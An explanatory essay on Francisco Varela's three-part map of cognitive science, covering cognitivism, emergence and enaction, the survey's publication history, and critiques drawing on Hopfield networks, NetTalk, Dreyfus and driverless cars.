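# Francisco Varela's map of cognitive science: cognitivism, emergence and enaction

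## The survey, its versions and the map it draws

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers. The name hardly existed before the mid-1970s. From 1975 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, put 20 million dollars into the field, and a journal followed in 1977 and a learned society in 1979, according to Le cerveau à tous les niveaux, a Montreal teaching project on the brain. About a decade later the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) wrote a short survey of the field that sorted its researchers into three positions. Cognitivism holds that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. Emergence, in Varela's usage, is the view that cognition is a global state arising from many simple connected units. Enaction, which Varela proposed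 against both, holds that a living system, through its history of interaction, brings forth the world that has meaning for it.

Varela came to the subject from the biology of vision. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1970 with a thesis on insect retinas, and in the following years he and the Chilean neurobiologist Humberto Maturana worked out the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. On this theory, a living thing is a network of processes that keeps making its own components. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Maturana and Varela concluded that living and knowing are closely connected, a view that few people in cognitive science shared. By the time of the survey, Varela held a chair at the CREA, a research centre for epistemology at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and was himself taking part in the dispute the survey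 described.

### One survey, several books

Varela wrote the survey in English as "Cognitive Science: A Cartography of Current Ideas", which Le cerveau à tous les niveaux dates to 1988. It seems never to have come out as a book in English. Varela's own publication list, current to July 2000 and preserved on Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela* page, includes Italian, French, Spanish, German and Portuguese versions but no English one.

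The Italian version came first. The magazine Doppiozero cites it as *Scienza e tecnologia della cognizione* (Hopefulmonster, Florence, 1987), so some form of the text existed before the date usually given for the English original. In the same year Varela wrote a technical report called "The Science and Technology of Cognition: Emergent Directions" for the oil company Shell, which he advised, and he gave a nine-page conference paper the same name. The survey probably grew out of that work, but the only evidence is the matching titles.

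Most people cite the French version, *Connaître les sciences cognitives* (1989), a 122-page book that Pierre Lavoie translated from Varela's English for Éditions du Seuil. A German translation, *Kognitionswissenschaft, Kognitionstechnik* (Suhrkamp), and a Spanish one, *Conocer* (Gedisa), followed in 1990. The Spanish edition kept the word "cartography" in its subtitle. (Varela's own list dates the French book to 1988 and gives Grijalbo as the Spanish publisher, but the library records are more reliable on both points.) In 1996 Seuil published a second edition, which Varela had updated, under the new title *Invitation aux sciences cognitives*.

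English readers usually rely on one of two substitutes. The shorter is Varela's *Whence Perceptual Meaning?*, an essay of about thirty pages published in 1992 in a volume he edited with the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The essay shares the manuscript's subtitle, and its notes cover cybernetics, cognitivism, self-organization and connectionism, and then Varela's own position. But the notes also cite a 1990 book and an article in press for 1992, so the essay cannot be the 1988 text unchanged. It is best treated as a reworking of the same material. Because a sentence in the essay may not appear in the book-length survey, anyone quoting should name the version.

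The longer substitute is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. It covers the same three positions, but it is 328 pages long and includes long discussions of Buddhist meditation and of phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience.

### Cybernetics as the common source

Varela starts his history before the digital computer became the standard model of the mind. In the 1992 essay he devotes a section to cybernetics, the science of feedback and control in animals and machines that flourished in the 1940s and 1950s. He thought other historians had neglected it, and in a note he criticizes Howard Gardner's well-known history of cognitive science, *The Mind's New Science*, for treating it superficially. He credits a collective research project at the CREA for much of his own account.

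The founding document is a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They idealized the neuron as a unit with two states, firing or silent, that fires when enough of its inputs fire. A unit with two inputs computes the logical operation "and" if it fires only when both inputs fire, and "or" if one is enough. A signal that blocks firing supplies "not". A large enough network of these units can evaluate any formula of propositional logic. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that a brain could be a logic machine and thought the operation of that machine, with no separate mental substance behind it.

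That paper contains two ideas, the logic and the network, which later researchers developed separately. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* (Ceruti and Damiano, 2018) traces both lines. Computationalists kept the logic. They described the mind as a sequence from input through processing to output, and by the late 1960s many of them held that the same mental state could occur in quite different hardware, which made the brain secondary.

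McCulloch himself moved in the opposite direction. He reasoned that genes could fix only the general scheme of the wiring among some ten billion neurons, and that the rest had to come from chance and learning. He therefore thought modellers should start with random connections and find out what the network comes to do in an environment. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in the late 1950s, took this further and redefined computation as any operation by which a self-organizing living system preserves itself. Maturana and Varela's autopoiesis belongs to this second line of work.

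Ceruti is not a neutral source on this history, since Varela wrote the preface to one of his books in 1989. But the claim of common ancestry does not depend on him, because the 1943 model already contains both ingredients. The Macy conferences, a series of meetings between 1946 and 1953 where the cyberneticists debated their ideas, also support the claim. Participants were already discussing how real brains seem to have no explicit rules or central logical processor, and do not appear to store information at exact addresses. These observations became the standard objections to cognitivism thirty years later.

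Varela's history of cognitive science has four stages, starting with cybernetics, but he thought only three of them were positions a researcher could still choose.

### The rings

The picture that usually illustrates the classification is a set of concentric circles on page 7 of *The Embodied Mind*. Direction from the centre shows a thinker's discipline, and distance shows how far the thinker has moved away from cognitivism. Cognitivism is at the centre, emergence is the middle ring and enaction is the outer ring. The centre holds the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and John McCarthy, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The middle ring holds the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the revival of neural network models, along with Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

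Dennett (1993) points out in *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind* that the chart descends from his own "view from the East Pole", a paper he had given in 1984. The East Pole was a joke name for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then the center of computational orthodoxy, with every other approach somewhere to the west. Varela cites the paper in the 1992 essay. He and his co-authors kept the pole with dissenters scattered around it and added the rings, which divide the dissenters into two camps.

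The argument between the rings depends mostly on two terms, "representation" and "pregiven world". A representation is an inner state that stands for some feature of the world and can be right or wrong about it. A pregiven world is one whose objects and properties are fixed before any creature perceives or acts. Varela's example in the survey is a kingfisher diving for a fish. Light bends where water meets air, so the fish is not where it appears to be. Varela argues that, on the cognitivist account, the bird's brain must contain a representation of Snell's law, the formula for that bending. The fish has a true position independent of the bird, and the bird's task is to represent it correctly. Varela rejects this description of the task because it assumes that the world as a creature knows it comes ready-made, so that knowing consists in copying it. He does not deny that there is a physical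 world, and Le cerveau à tous les niveaux guards against that misreading.

Each position also has to answer the same three questions. Whitaker (2001), in *Enactive Cognitive Science in Context*, collects all nine answers from *The Embodied Mind*. In paraphrase they are:

| | Cognitivism | Emergence | Enaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is cognition? | Processing information by manipulating symbols according to rules | The appearance of global states in a network of simple components | A history of structural coupling that brings forth a world |
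| How does it work? | Through any device that can hold and manipulate discrete symbols; the device responds to their physical form, never to their meaning | Local rules govern each unit, and other rules change the connections between units | Through a many-levelled network of interconnected subnetworks for sensing and moving |
| How does one know that it works well? | The symbols fit some aspect of the real world, and the processing solves the problem given to the system | The emergent properties match a recognizable ability that solves the required task | The system finds a place in a world that is already under way, as young animals do when they grow up, or helps to form a new world, as species do over evolutionary time |

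Structural coupling is a history of interactions in which a system's own structure determines which outside events change it, and how. The cognitivist and emergent answers also appear in the 1996 edition of the survey, in nearly the same words. The reference for the enactive column should be *The Embodied Mind*, page 206.

The bottom row, on what counts as success, is the most important to read closely. A cognitivist and a connectionist (someone who models cognition with networks whose connections change with experience) can disagree completely about how cognition works and still judge each other's models by the same standard, because both define success as solving a task that someone has set. The enactive answer involves no set task and no one to judge the result. A young animal succeeds if it finds its way into the life of its species, whether or not anything in its head matches anything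 outside.

### Periods, rivals or levels?

The three positions became prominent in sequence. Cognitivism dominated from the mid-1950s to the 1980s, connectionists challenged it from about 1980, and embodied approaches gained strength around 1990. This sequence is a fair record of who held the leading posts and grants, but a poor history of the ideas, some of which appeared much earlier. Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a simple machine that learned to recognize patterns by changing its connections, in 1958, when cognitivism was young. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had anticipated parts of enaction in the early 1940s. UPop's *Qu'est-ce qu'un concept scientifique ?* (2011), a public lecture on Varela, therefore warns against treating the rings as separate eras.

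The approaches are partly compatible, because each ring can include the mechanisms of the one inside it. Varela kept symbols but preferred to treat them as a higher-level description of properties whose real basis is a distributed network, much as one can describe a crowd's movement without listing every step. He also accepted networks, provided they can act on their surroundings and have a body shaped by their history. The enactive answer to the second question is itself a kind of network.

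The three approaches do not nest on the question of whether the world is pregiven. Cognitivists and connectionists both assume that it is, and disagree about whether symbols or patterns of network activity represent it. Enactivists reject that assumption, so treating the approaches as accounts of different levels cannot reconcile them. The line between the inner two rings therefore marks a dispute about machinery, which experiments and working models could in principle settle, while the outer line marks a dispute about what knowing is. Drawing both as circles of the same kind makes the step from emergence to enaction look like a continuation of the field's existing direction. *The Embodied Mind* presents it that way: connectionism brought cognitive science closer to the brain, and enaction would bring it closer still to lived history.

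The outer ring also groups thinkers so different that it is hard to name one positive claim they would all accept. Jean Piaget studied how children's thinking grows out of what they do with their hands and eyes. UPop places him close to enaction but notes that for Piaget, action shapes the child's mind, whereas Varela has mind and world emerging together. The philosopher Richard Rorty attacked the picture of the mind as a mirror of nature and offered no theory of how perception works. Rodney Brooks built robots. One design of the kind he favoured follows a wall without any map of it. The robot drifts slightly towards the wall as it moves, a sensor turns it away when it gets too close, and the balance of the two tendencies keeps it alongside. Maturana tied cognition to self-producing life, and by that standard a robot that somebody else assembled has no cognition. John Holland invented genetic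 algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection.

The people in the outer ring of the polar chart share a distance from the centre, but they may not be near one another. Two points on opposite sides of the ring are further apart than either is from the centre. Dennett called finding common cause among these people "a heroic application of the principle of charity", and added that, on this account, someone could be an enactivist without realizing it.

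A few members' own writing supports their place there. A 1985 article by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman with Christine Skarda has a section headed "A retraction on 'representation'", and in his notes Varela draws attention to the heading. He knew he was stretching the work of others to fit. He cites one collection of papers on evolution and learning in support of his view, but concedes that "many of the contributors would not agree with our readings of their work".

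## Cognitivism: the mind as symbol processing, and Varela's objections

Cognitivism took shape in 1956, at meetings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and at Dartmouth College, where Simon, Chomsky, McCarthy and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky put forward the ideas that guided the field for a generation. Varela, Thompson and Rosch, in *The Embodied Mind*, set out the hypothesis in enough detail to show which part of it each objection affects. In outline:

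1. Intelligent behaviour requires representations. Someone takes an umbrella because she represents the weather as wet, and other things being equal she does well if the representation is accurate.
2. These representations exist physically, as symbols in a code in the brain or the machine. This is the controversial step. It is meant to explain how a belief, which is about something, can also cause an arm to move.
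3. The machine responds only to the physical form of the symbols and has no access to what they stand for.
4. The rules are such that operations on form nevertheless respect meaning.

Suppose a machine stores two strings of marks, "R → W" and "R". Its one rule is that if it holds a string with an arrow, and a separate copy of whatever is to the left of the arrow, it writes whatever is to the right. So it writes "W", and it has only matched shapes to do so. But if R stands for "it is raining" and W for "the street is wet", the machine has drawn a valid conclusion. The rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the letters stand for. An engineer could just as easily build in the reverse rule, which writes "R" on finding "R → W" and "W", but that machine would conclude that it was raining even if the street was wet only because a water main had burst.

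Newell and Simon gave the boldest version of cognitivism in 1976, when they held that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Froese, 2007, *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*). "Sufficient" means that a suitable symbol-processing machine could be intelligent, and "necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, must be a physical symbol system.

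The same word can exist as ink, sound or voltage, so a symbol in the brain could be a pattern of activity spread over a large area. Cognitivists therefore do not expect to find little symbols by looking inside the skull. Varela and colleagues explicitly accept this, which weakens one of their own objections.

### Rotating images and detecting edges

Behaviourists, who dominated American experimental psychology from the 1920s, studied stimuli and responses and treated everything in between as a black box. The computer gave psychologists a scientifically respectable way to discuss what happened in between. Varela and his co-authors describe its first effect on psychology as liberating, and their main example is mental images.

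In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of solid shapes, each made of ten cubes joined face to face. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, turned by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so turning could not make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". For matching pairs, response time rose in a straight line with the angle, from about one second at 0 degrees to four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average rate was roughly 60 degrees a second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing flat on the page.

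People seem to rotate shapes in their heads at a steady speed. This is awkward for a strict cognitivist, because a program that stores a shape as a list of coordinates can compute a large rotation as quickly as a small one. Stephen Kosslyn found a similar effect for distance. People who had memorized a map of an imaginary island took longer to shift their attention between places that were farther apart.

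A dispute followed, and Varela cites papers on it from 1979 and 1981 in the 1992 essay. Zenon Pylyshyn, the leading critic, held that images are a by-product of symbolic computation and play no causal role themselves. He argued that people know how long it takes to look across a real map and reproduce that timing when asked to imagine doing it. He reported that the distance effect disappeared when people only had to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another. Kosslyn proposed a compromise based on computer graphics, in which language-like descriptions in memory generate a picture-like display. A year later Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker found the distance effect in a task where nobody had mentioned images or scanning, so it is hard to explain their result as people acting out an instruction.

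Cognitivism can still fit these data, since Kosslyn's model was itself a computer program, but only if "symbol" covers more than sentences in a code.

The best-known biological support came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and published the results in 1962. Many cells fired strongly only when a bar or edge in one small patch of the visual field was at a particular angle. Neuroscientists came to call such cells feature detectors. They pictured vision as a sequence in which early cells pick out edges, colours and movements, and later stages assemble objects, draw on memory and prepare an action.

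Varela and colleagues accept the recordings but dispute this interpretation. In an awake animal, the responses also change with sounds, the tilt of the body and even posture, which would be unexpected in a detector of a single feature. They go too far in writing that the specific responses occur only under anaesthesia, because Robert Wurtz had found similar cells in awake monkeys by 1969. Still, Hubel and Wiesel's data alone do not establish the relay picture. They show that a cell that prefers vertical edges carries information about edges, but not that the brain treats this information as a symbol and applies rules to it.

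### Speed, damage, infants and meaning

*The Embodied Mind* presents four general objections to cognitivism, three of them on page 86. The first two were not original to Varela, and he and his co-authors introduce them as widely acknowledged deficiencies.

One objection is that a symbolic program will be slow at seeing, because it applies its rules one at a time and analysing an image takes a very large number of operations. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard quantified the problem in a 1982 paper that Varela cites. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, and people carry out complex acts of perception in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain has time for fewer than a hundred steps in a row. This rules out any theory on which recognizing a face takes thousands of consecutive rule applications, but it does not rule out symbols, because many rules could operate at once. Varela and his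 co-authors reply that the search for parallel methods had met with little success. That was a fair report on the research of the 1980s, but it does not show that such methods are impossible in principle.

Varela also objects that losing any one symbol or rule causes a serious malfunction in a symbolic system, whereas brains often keep working after injury. But if a symbol can be a pattern spread across the brain, as conceded earlier, a symbolic mind can tolerate local damage as well as any other. Engineers also protect digital records by storing them redundantly. And brains are less robust than the contrast suggests, since a small stroke can destroy the ability to recognize faces while leaving most other abilities intact. The objection is much stronger against the programs of the time than against the cognitivist hypothesis itself.

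Early researchers wanted to match highly trained adults, so they worked on translating languages and on a "general problem solver". As those projects shrank to narrower tasks, many researchers concluded that they had to "invert the expert and the child in the scale of performances". Varela and colleagues consider a baby's intelligence deeper than an expert's, since a baby learns a language from scattered everyday remarks and finds meaningful objects in "a sea of lights". They add that tiny insects perform ordinary tasks faster than a symbolic program can.

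This was good advice about what to study, but it has a gap as an argument against symbols, because babies may use symbols to do tasks that programmers find hard. Chomsky also centred his work on how children acquire language, and he concluded that they must be born with a good deal of grammatical structure, so both sides can use infants as evidence. A cognitivist can also say that the real test is grammar and inference, where an exact symbolic description seems indispensable. Varela and his co-authors admit that this view has much in its favour, but object that it restricts cognition to its most specialized forms.

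The fourth objection, on pages 41–42 and 99–100, concerns the origin of meaning and is the most serious because it applies to the hypothesis itself. A computer's operations fit the meanings of its symbols only because programmers built every relevant distinction of meaning into the form of the code. Brains have no programmer, so the cognitivist must explain how symbols in the brain come to mean anything, and the example of the computer doesn't explain this. The gap is easy to miss in a laboratory task with a fixed set of pictures, since the experimenter can say which symbol goes with which picture. Without the experimenter, we could not tell what the symbols mean, just as we could not interpret the bit patterns in a computer whose manual has been lost.

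Varela and colleagues go too far when they write that "we have no idea" how the brain's symbols would get their meaning, because cognitivists had a candidate theory. Fodor had proposed in 1987 that a symbol means *cow* because cows cause it. But a horse on a dark night might cause it too, and then the symbol seems to mean *cow or horse in the dark*, which would make mistakes impossible. Fodor answered that horses trigger the symbol only because cows do, while cows would trigger it even if horses did not. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works, and the success of computers did nothing to support the theory.

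### Chess, driving and the background

Chapter 8 of *The Embodied Mind* opens by comparing chess with driving. Every possible state of a chess game is easy to specify, because the board and pieces are fixed and rules settle which moves are legal. Someone programming a robot to drive through a city can also list items, such as wheels, red lights and other cars, but must then decide whether the robot should attend to pedestrians, the weather or the country's driving customs. Such questions have no natural end, and driving involves what Varela and colleagues call "ever-receding levels of detail". People cope because they have a background, the unstated know-how and common sense that any particular skill relies on. Varela and colleagues think it "difficult, perhaps impossible" to turn this know-how into explicit statements. They conclude that researchers should put it at the centre of the theory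 and stop treating it as something that better rules will eventually cover.

In the 1992 essay, Varela credits two sources for this argument. One is *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a Chilean engineer and former government minister. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, because what counts as water depends on why the person is asking, and no definition of "water" would settle that.

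The other debt is to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, whose *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes how people acquire skills. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) gives a later version. A learner driver starts with rules about features that anyone can recognize, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. With some practice she goes by the sound of the engine, which cannot be put into words. Then the number of things she could attend to becomes overwhelming, and she copes by choosing a plan that lets her ignore most of them. Eventually she sees at once that she is taking an off-ramp too fast, and her foot eases off the pedal without any calculation. On this account, experts no longer rely on the rules that helped them as beginners. Dreyfus thinks the same is true of chess, where strong players can move every five to ten seconds with little loss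 of quality. A chess program that wins by searching through millions of positions therefore shows that chess is a closed domain, but it is little evidence of how people play.

Froese describes Dreyfus's argument that adding more rules, including rules about when the other rules matter, leads to a regress. "Facts and rules are, by themselves, meaningless", Dreyfus writes, and somebody has to specify which ones are relevant in a given situation. But a statement about relevance is another fact, which also needs a context before anyone can apply it.

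Cognitivists have good replies. A finite set of rules can cover an endless variety of situations, just as a page of rules generates every possible game of chess and a finite grammar generates unlimited sentences. Varela's side can answer that chess positions all come from the same few pieces and rules, whereas a driver may meet something that fits no category anyone has prepared. Still, that shows only that the rules would be hard to write. Experts' unawareness of following rules does not help Dreyfus either, because cognitivists say that most mental processing is inaccessible to consciousness. The regress would be decisive only if every rule needed another rule to apply it, but in a machine the wiring eventually applies a rule without needing another.

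In 1984 Douglas Lenat took up the challenge directly by starting Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements. After nearly four decades it held tens of millions of statements but had not produced a machine with ordinary common sense. That is evidence for Varela's side, though a cognitivist could always argue that the project needs more time. Froese describes the philosophical dispute as a stalemate, because each side starts from assumptions that the other can reject. Newell and Simon agreed that only sustained research could settle whether their hypothesis was right.

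### What driverless cars show

Machines can now drive, the task Varela chose as his example. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. In Waymo's published comparisons, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

How far this counts against the argument from background depends on how much of the driving comes from written rules. In 2007 a great deal of it did. That year Stanford's car Junior came second in a race through a mock town, organized by the American military research agency DARPA. Junior switched between thirteen hand-designed modes for situations such as waiting at a junction. The organizers had closed the course to the public, which made driving a little more like chess.

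Today's self-driving cars learn most of what they do. In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which large neural networks, trained on driving data, recognize what is around the car, predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate layer checks the path before the car takes it. The cars also use prepared detailed maps, and remote human staff answer queries from the cars in ambiguous situations. Waymo gives no figure for how much of the software is hand-written, but its engineers got this far by training networks on examples of people driving, rather than by completing the list of rules. This let them use the drivers' background know-how without having to spell it out.

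Driving also remains open-ended. Driverless cars have driven into construction zones and emergency scenes. Dreyfus had identified one way this could happen. Any two situations are alike in countless respects, so a network may learn to group them differently from people. A human driver takes a row of patrol cars across the lanes as an order to stop, but a network might treat them as slow traffic to go around. This may or may not explain the actual cases. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and such mistakes are weak evidence of overall competence or incompetence.

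Varela was right to doubt that anyone would write down the common sense that driving requires. But driverless cars count against his larger conclusion, that common sense cannot take the form of representations of a pregiven world. A car depends on thousands of representations, such as an estimate that a cyclist is four metres ahead, which stands for a feature of the road and can be wrong. Varela and colleagues equate common sense with "our bodily and social history". The cars have no such history of their own, only a record of other people's, and that record has been enough for them to drive on ordinary streets with fewer injuries than people do.

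## Emergence: the mind as a self-organizing network, and what Varela found missing

The networks that steer driverless cars come from the research in the middle ring of Varela's chart. He called this ring "emergence" because the whole network does something that no part of it does alone. Each unit responds only to its neighbours, yet together the units can reach what Varela and colleagues call a "mutually satisfactory state" without a central processor directing them. The blog post *Enaction in a nutshell from Varela's "Whence perceptual meaning"* (2011) quotes a nearly identical sentence from pages 243–244 of the 1992 essay.

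Varela and his co-authors also find emergence outside the brain, in lasers, chemical reactions, immune systems and ecology, and admit that no single formal theory covers all of these. Their simplest example is a ring of eighty cells, each on or off, in which every cell follows the same fixed rule about its two neighbours. Depending on the rule, the ring becomes all on or all off, settles into a fixed pattern, repeats a cycle or keeps changing with no visible regularity. The ring doesn't learn or remember, and Varela credits the physicist John Hopfield with the main idea behind networks that do.

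### How a network settles

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. In Hopfield's example, the memory should return the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier when given "& Wannier, (1941)". In the version that is easiest to follow, every unit has the value 1 or −1, and every pair of units has a weighted connection. To store a pattern, one sets each weight to 1 if the two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each unit multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the value 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

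Suppose four units store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), and an error then changes the second unit to 1. The network now starts from (1, 1, 1, −1), and the second unit receives this input:

| From | Current value | Weight to unit 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum** | | | **−3** |

The sum is negative, so the second unit goes back to −1, which restores the stored pattern. The order of updating makes no difference here, because the other three units receive sums of 1, 1 and −1, which match their current values.

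Hopfield showed why the network comes to rest. He multiplied the weight between each pair of units by their two current values, added up the results and reversed the sign. He called this number the energy. It is 0 for the corrupted pattern above and −6 for the stored one. As long as each connection has the same weight in both directions, no update can raise the energy, so it falls until no update can lower it further. The network then rests in an attractor, a state that it reaches from a range of starting points. Nobody has to design the weights either, because they could come from a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, under which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together.

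Larger networks are less reliable. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of thirty units and found that it nearly always recovered the nearest one if the starting point had up to five units wrong. With twelve wrong, it succeeded about one time in five. When he started the units in random states, about 85 percent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 percent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". A network can hold roughly fifteen patterns per hundred units before the errors become severe, and continuing to add patterns makes all of them irretrievable.

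The network settles into those meaningless states the same way it settles into the memories, and nothing inside it distinguishes the two. One can tell them apart only by checking them against Hopfield's list of what he had stored.

### A network that learned to read aloud

NetTalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, is Varela's example of a trained network. Its input was a window of seven letters that moved along a text one letter at a time, and its task was to give the sound of the middle letter. Each position in the window had 29 units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and the gaps between words, for a total of 203 input units. These fed 80 intermediate units, which fed 26 output units for features of speech such as the position of the tongue and the stress on a syllable. A speech synthesizer turned the output into sound.

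Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NetTalk by backpropagation. The procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. The correct answers came from a phonetic transcription of about a thousand words of a child's informal speech. After about fifty passes through this text, NetTalk produced the right sound for 95 percent of the letters. On a new passage from the same child, it scored 78 percent. Varela and colleagues report that many listeners found its English "deficient but comprehensible".

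Nobody gave NetTalk the rule that *c* is usually soft before *e* and *i*, but its output largely followed such rules. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the intermediate units, they found that vowels and consonants produced clearly different patterns of activity. So a network can acquire orderly internal distinctions that nobody programmed. But NetTalk's builders had chosen the letters and the speech features, and a transcriber had determined every correct answer. Varela and his co-authors compare this kind of learning to imitating an instructor.

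### Counting connections in the brain

Varela also argued that the brain itself works by emergence. Part of his evidence was the finding, described earlier, that cells in the visual cortex change their responses with sound and posture. He and his co-authors added that these cells respond to activity far outside the patch of the visual field they are supposed to monitor.

Signals from the eye stop at the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) on their way to the visual cortex. Varela and colleagues object to the textbook description of the LGN as a relay. They report that 80 percent of an LGN cell's input comes from other parts of the brain, and that more fibres run from the cortex down to the LGN than run up. They conclude that one could just as well read the sequence backwards, and they compare vision to conversation at a cocktail party.

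The figure is sound and, if anything, too low. Later electron microscope counts, mostly in cats, found that only 5 to 10 percent of the connections on these cells come from the retina. But the number of connections is a poor guide to their importance. In 1998 the neuroscientists Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery distinguished drivers, the inputs that determine what a cell responds to, from modulators, which adjust how strongly and in what rhythm it responds. The few retinal connections are large and powerful, and they are the drivers. An LGN cell responds to a small spot of light in much the same way as the retinal cells that feed it. The cortical cells that send fibres back mostly prefer edges at a particular angle, but the LGN cells adopt little of that preference.

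So the sequence can't be read backwards just as well. The state of the rest of the brain does affect what gets through, which differs, for instance, between sleeping and waking. This refutes a strict one-way relay, but few cognitivists need one, because a symbolic program can also adjust its own input. Varela and his co-authors also state as a rule that whenever one brain region connects to another, the second connects back, with "two or three minor exceptions". The LGN sends no fibres to the retina, so the pathway from the eye is an exception, and an important one for a theory of vision.

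They thought the model closest to this anatomy was adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg developed with Gail Carpenter. In its two-layer network, activity from the input travels up and meets a pattern coming down from memory, which represents a category. If the two match well enough, they reinforce each other and the network refines the category. If they don't, the network drops that category and tries another. It can sort letters into classes without anyone supplying the classes beforehand.

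### Symbols as a description of networks

In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela and his co-authors compare symbols to the genetic code to show how symbols can be a higher-level description of a network. Biologists say that three letters of DNA "code for" a particular amino acid, which is a useful and reliable description. But the letters specify the amino acid only inside a working cell, amid thousands of chemical reactions. Biologists can leave these reactions out because they are so regular. In the same way, "she inferred that it was raining" may describe the orderly behaviour of a large network that contains no sentence with that meaning.

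Their example from cognitive science is a model by Paul Smolensky that answers questions about electrical circuits. An observer can describe its answers as inferences from the laws of circuits, but the model never uses those laws. It contains many fragments of knowledge, and the answer is the state in which they fit together best.

Smolensky argued in 1988 that the real laws of thinking apply to units smaller than symbols. Martínez-Freire, in *En defensa de la teoría de la representación en ciencias cognitivas*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "ball" in "the ball broke the window" and in "the boy held the ball". In a network, the part of the activity that stands for the ball differs somewhat between the two sentences because it includes the ball's context.

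Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought this was what was wrong with networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They held that the two abilities go together because both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A network that stores each thought as its own pattern could have one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that if connectionists build a network that can't have one without the other, they have merely found a way to run a symbolic program on unusual hardware.

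Varela and his co-authors reply that this gives too much weight to language and logic. That may be right about cognition in general, but it leaves the problem unsolved for creatures that have language. By 1995 Smolensky had addressed this problem with a combined design in which all mental representations are patterns spread over a network, and some of those patterns, in the central parts of higher thought, also have the structure of symbols. Fodor rejected this proposal in print the following year.

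Later experiments gave Fodor and Pylyshyn some support. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands and found that a network that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" almost always failed at "jump twice". But the weakness lay in the training, at least for tasks of this kind. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as well as people did.

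### A world that someone else has specified

Varela's main complaint about connectionism applies even if networks can do everything that symbolic programs do. In *The Embodied Mind*, chiefly on pages 133–140 and 148, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Connectionists replace symbols with patterns of activity, but each pattern still stands for some feature of the world.
2. A pattern counts as correct if it helps the network to solve the required task.
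3. Somebody outside the network has chosen the task, and has divided the world into the items that it involves, before the network does anything.
4. The network's states therefore have their meaning from that person, and connectionism does not explain how anything comes to mean something to the system itself.

The models of the time fit this description well. Hopfield wrote that if his network were used for vision, some other process should already have extracted the features. NetTalk's world consisted of 29 characters and a transcriber's answers. Varela and colleagues think the assumption is more dangerous in work on networks than in cognitivism, because it has become "tacit and unquestioned" there, while cognitivists at least defend it openly. They most want an explanation of how a living creature settles which problems are worth attending to.

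The objection is weaker for adaptive resonance, because nobody specifies which categories the network should form. It still applies, because the modeller chooses the form of the network's input.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. A shepherd decides what a sheepdog has to do, trains it and judges the result, yet the sheep surely mean something to the dog. So an outsider's choice of task can't be why nothing means anything to NetTalk. The dog differs from NetTalk in having a life of its own, which can go well or badly for it. Varela may have had this difference in mind, but if so, his objection to connectionism is not really that it still assumes a pregiven world.

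He and his co-authors build another argument on a remark by Marvin Minsky. Minsky wrote that brains are mainly occupied with changing themselves, so one can't separate the process from its product as one can in a car factory. They infer that a brain has operational closure, meaning that the results of its processes are those same processes, and that such systems "do not operate by representation". This does not follow. A surveyor who corrects her map also changes how she will survey tomorrow, but the map still represents the terrain and can still be wrong.

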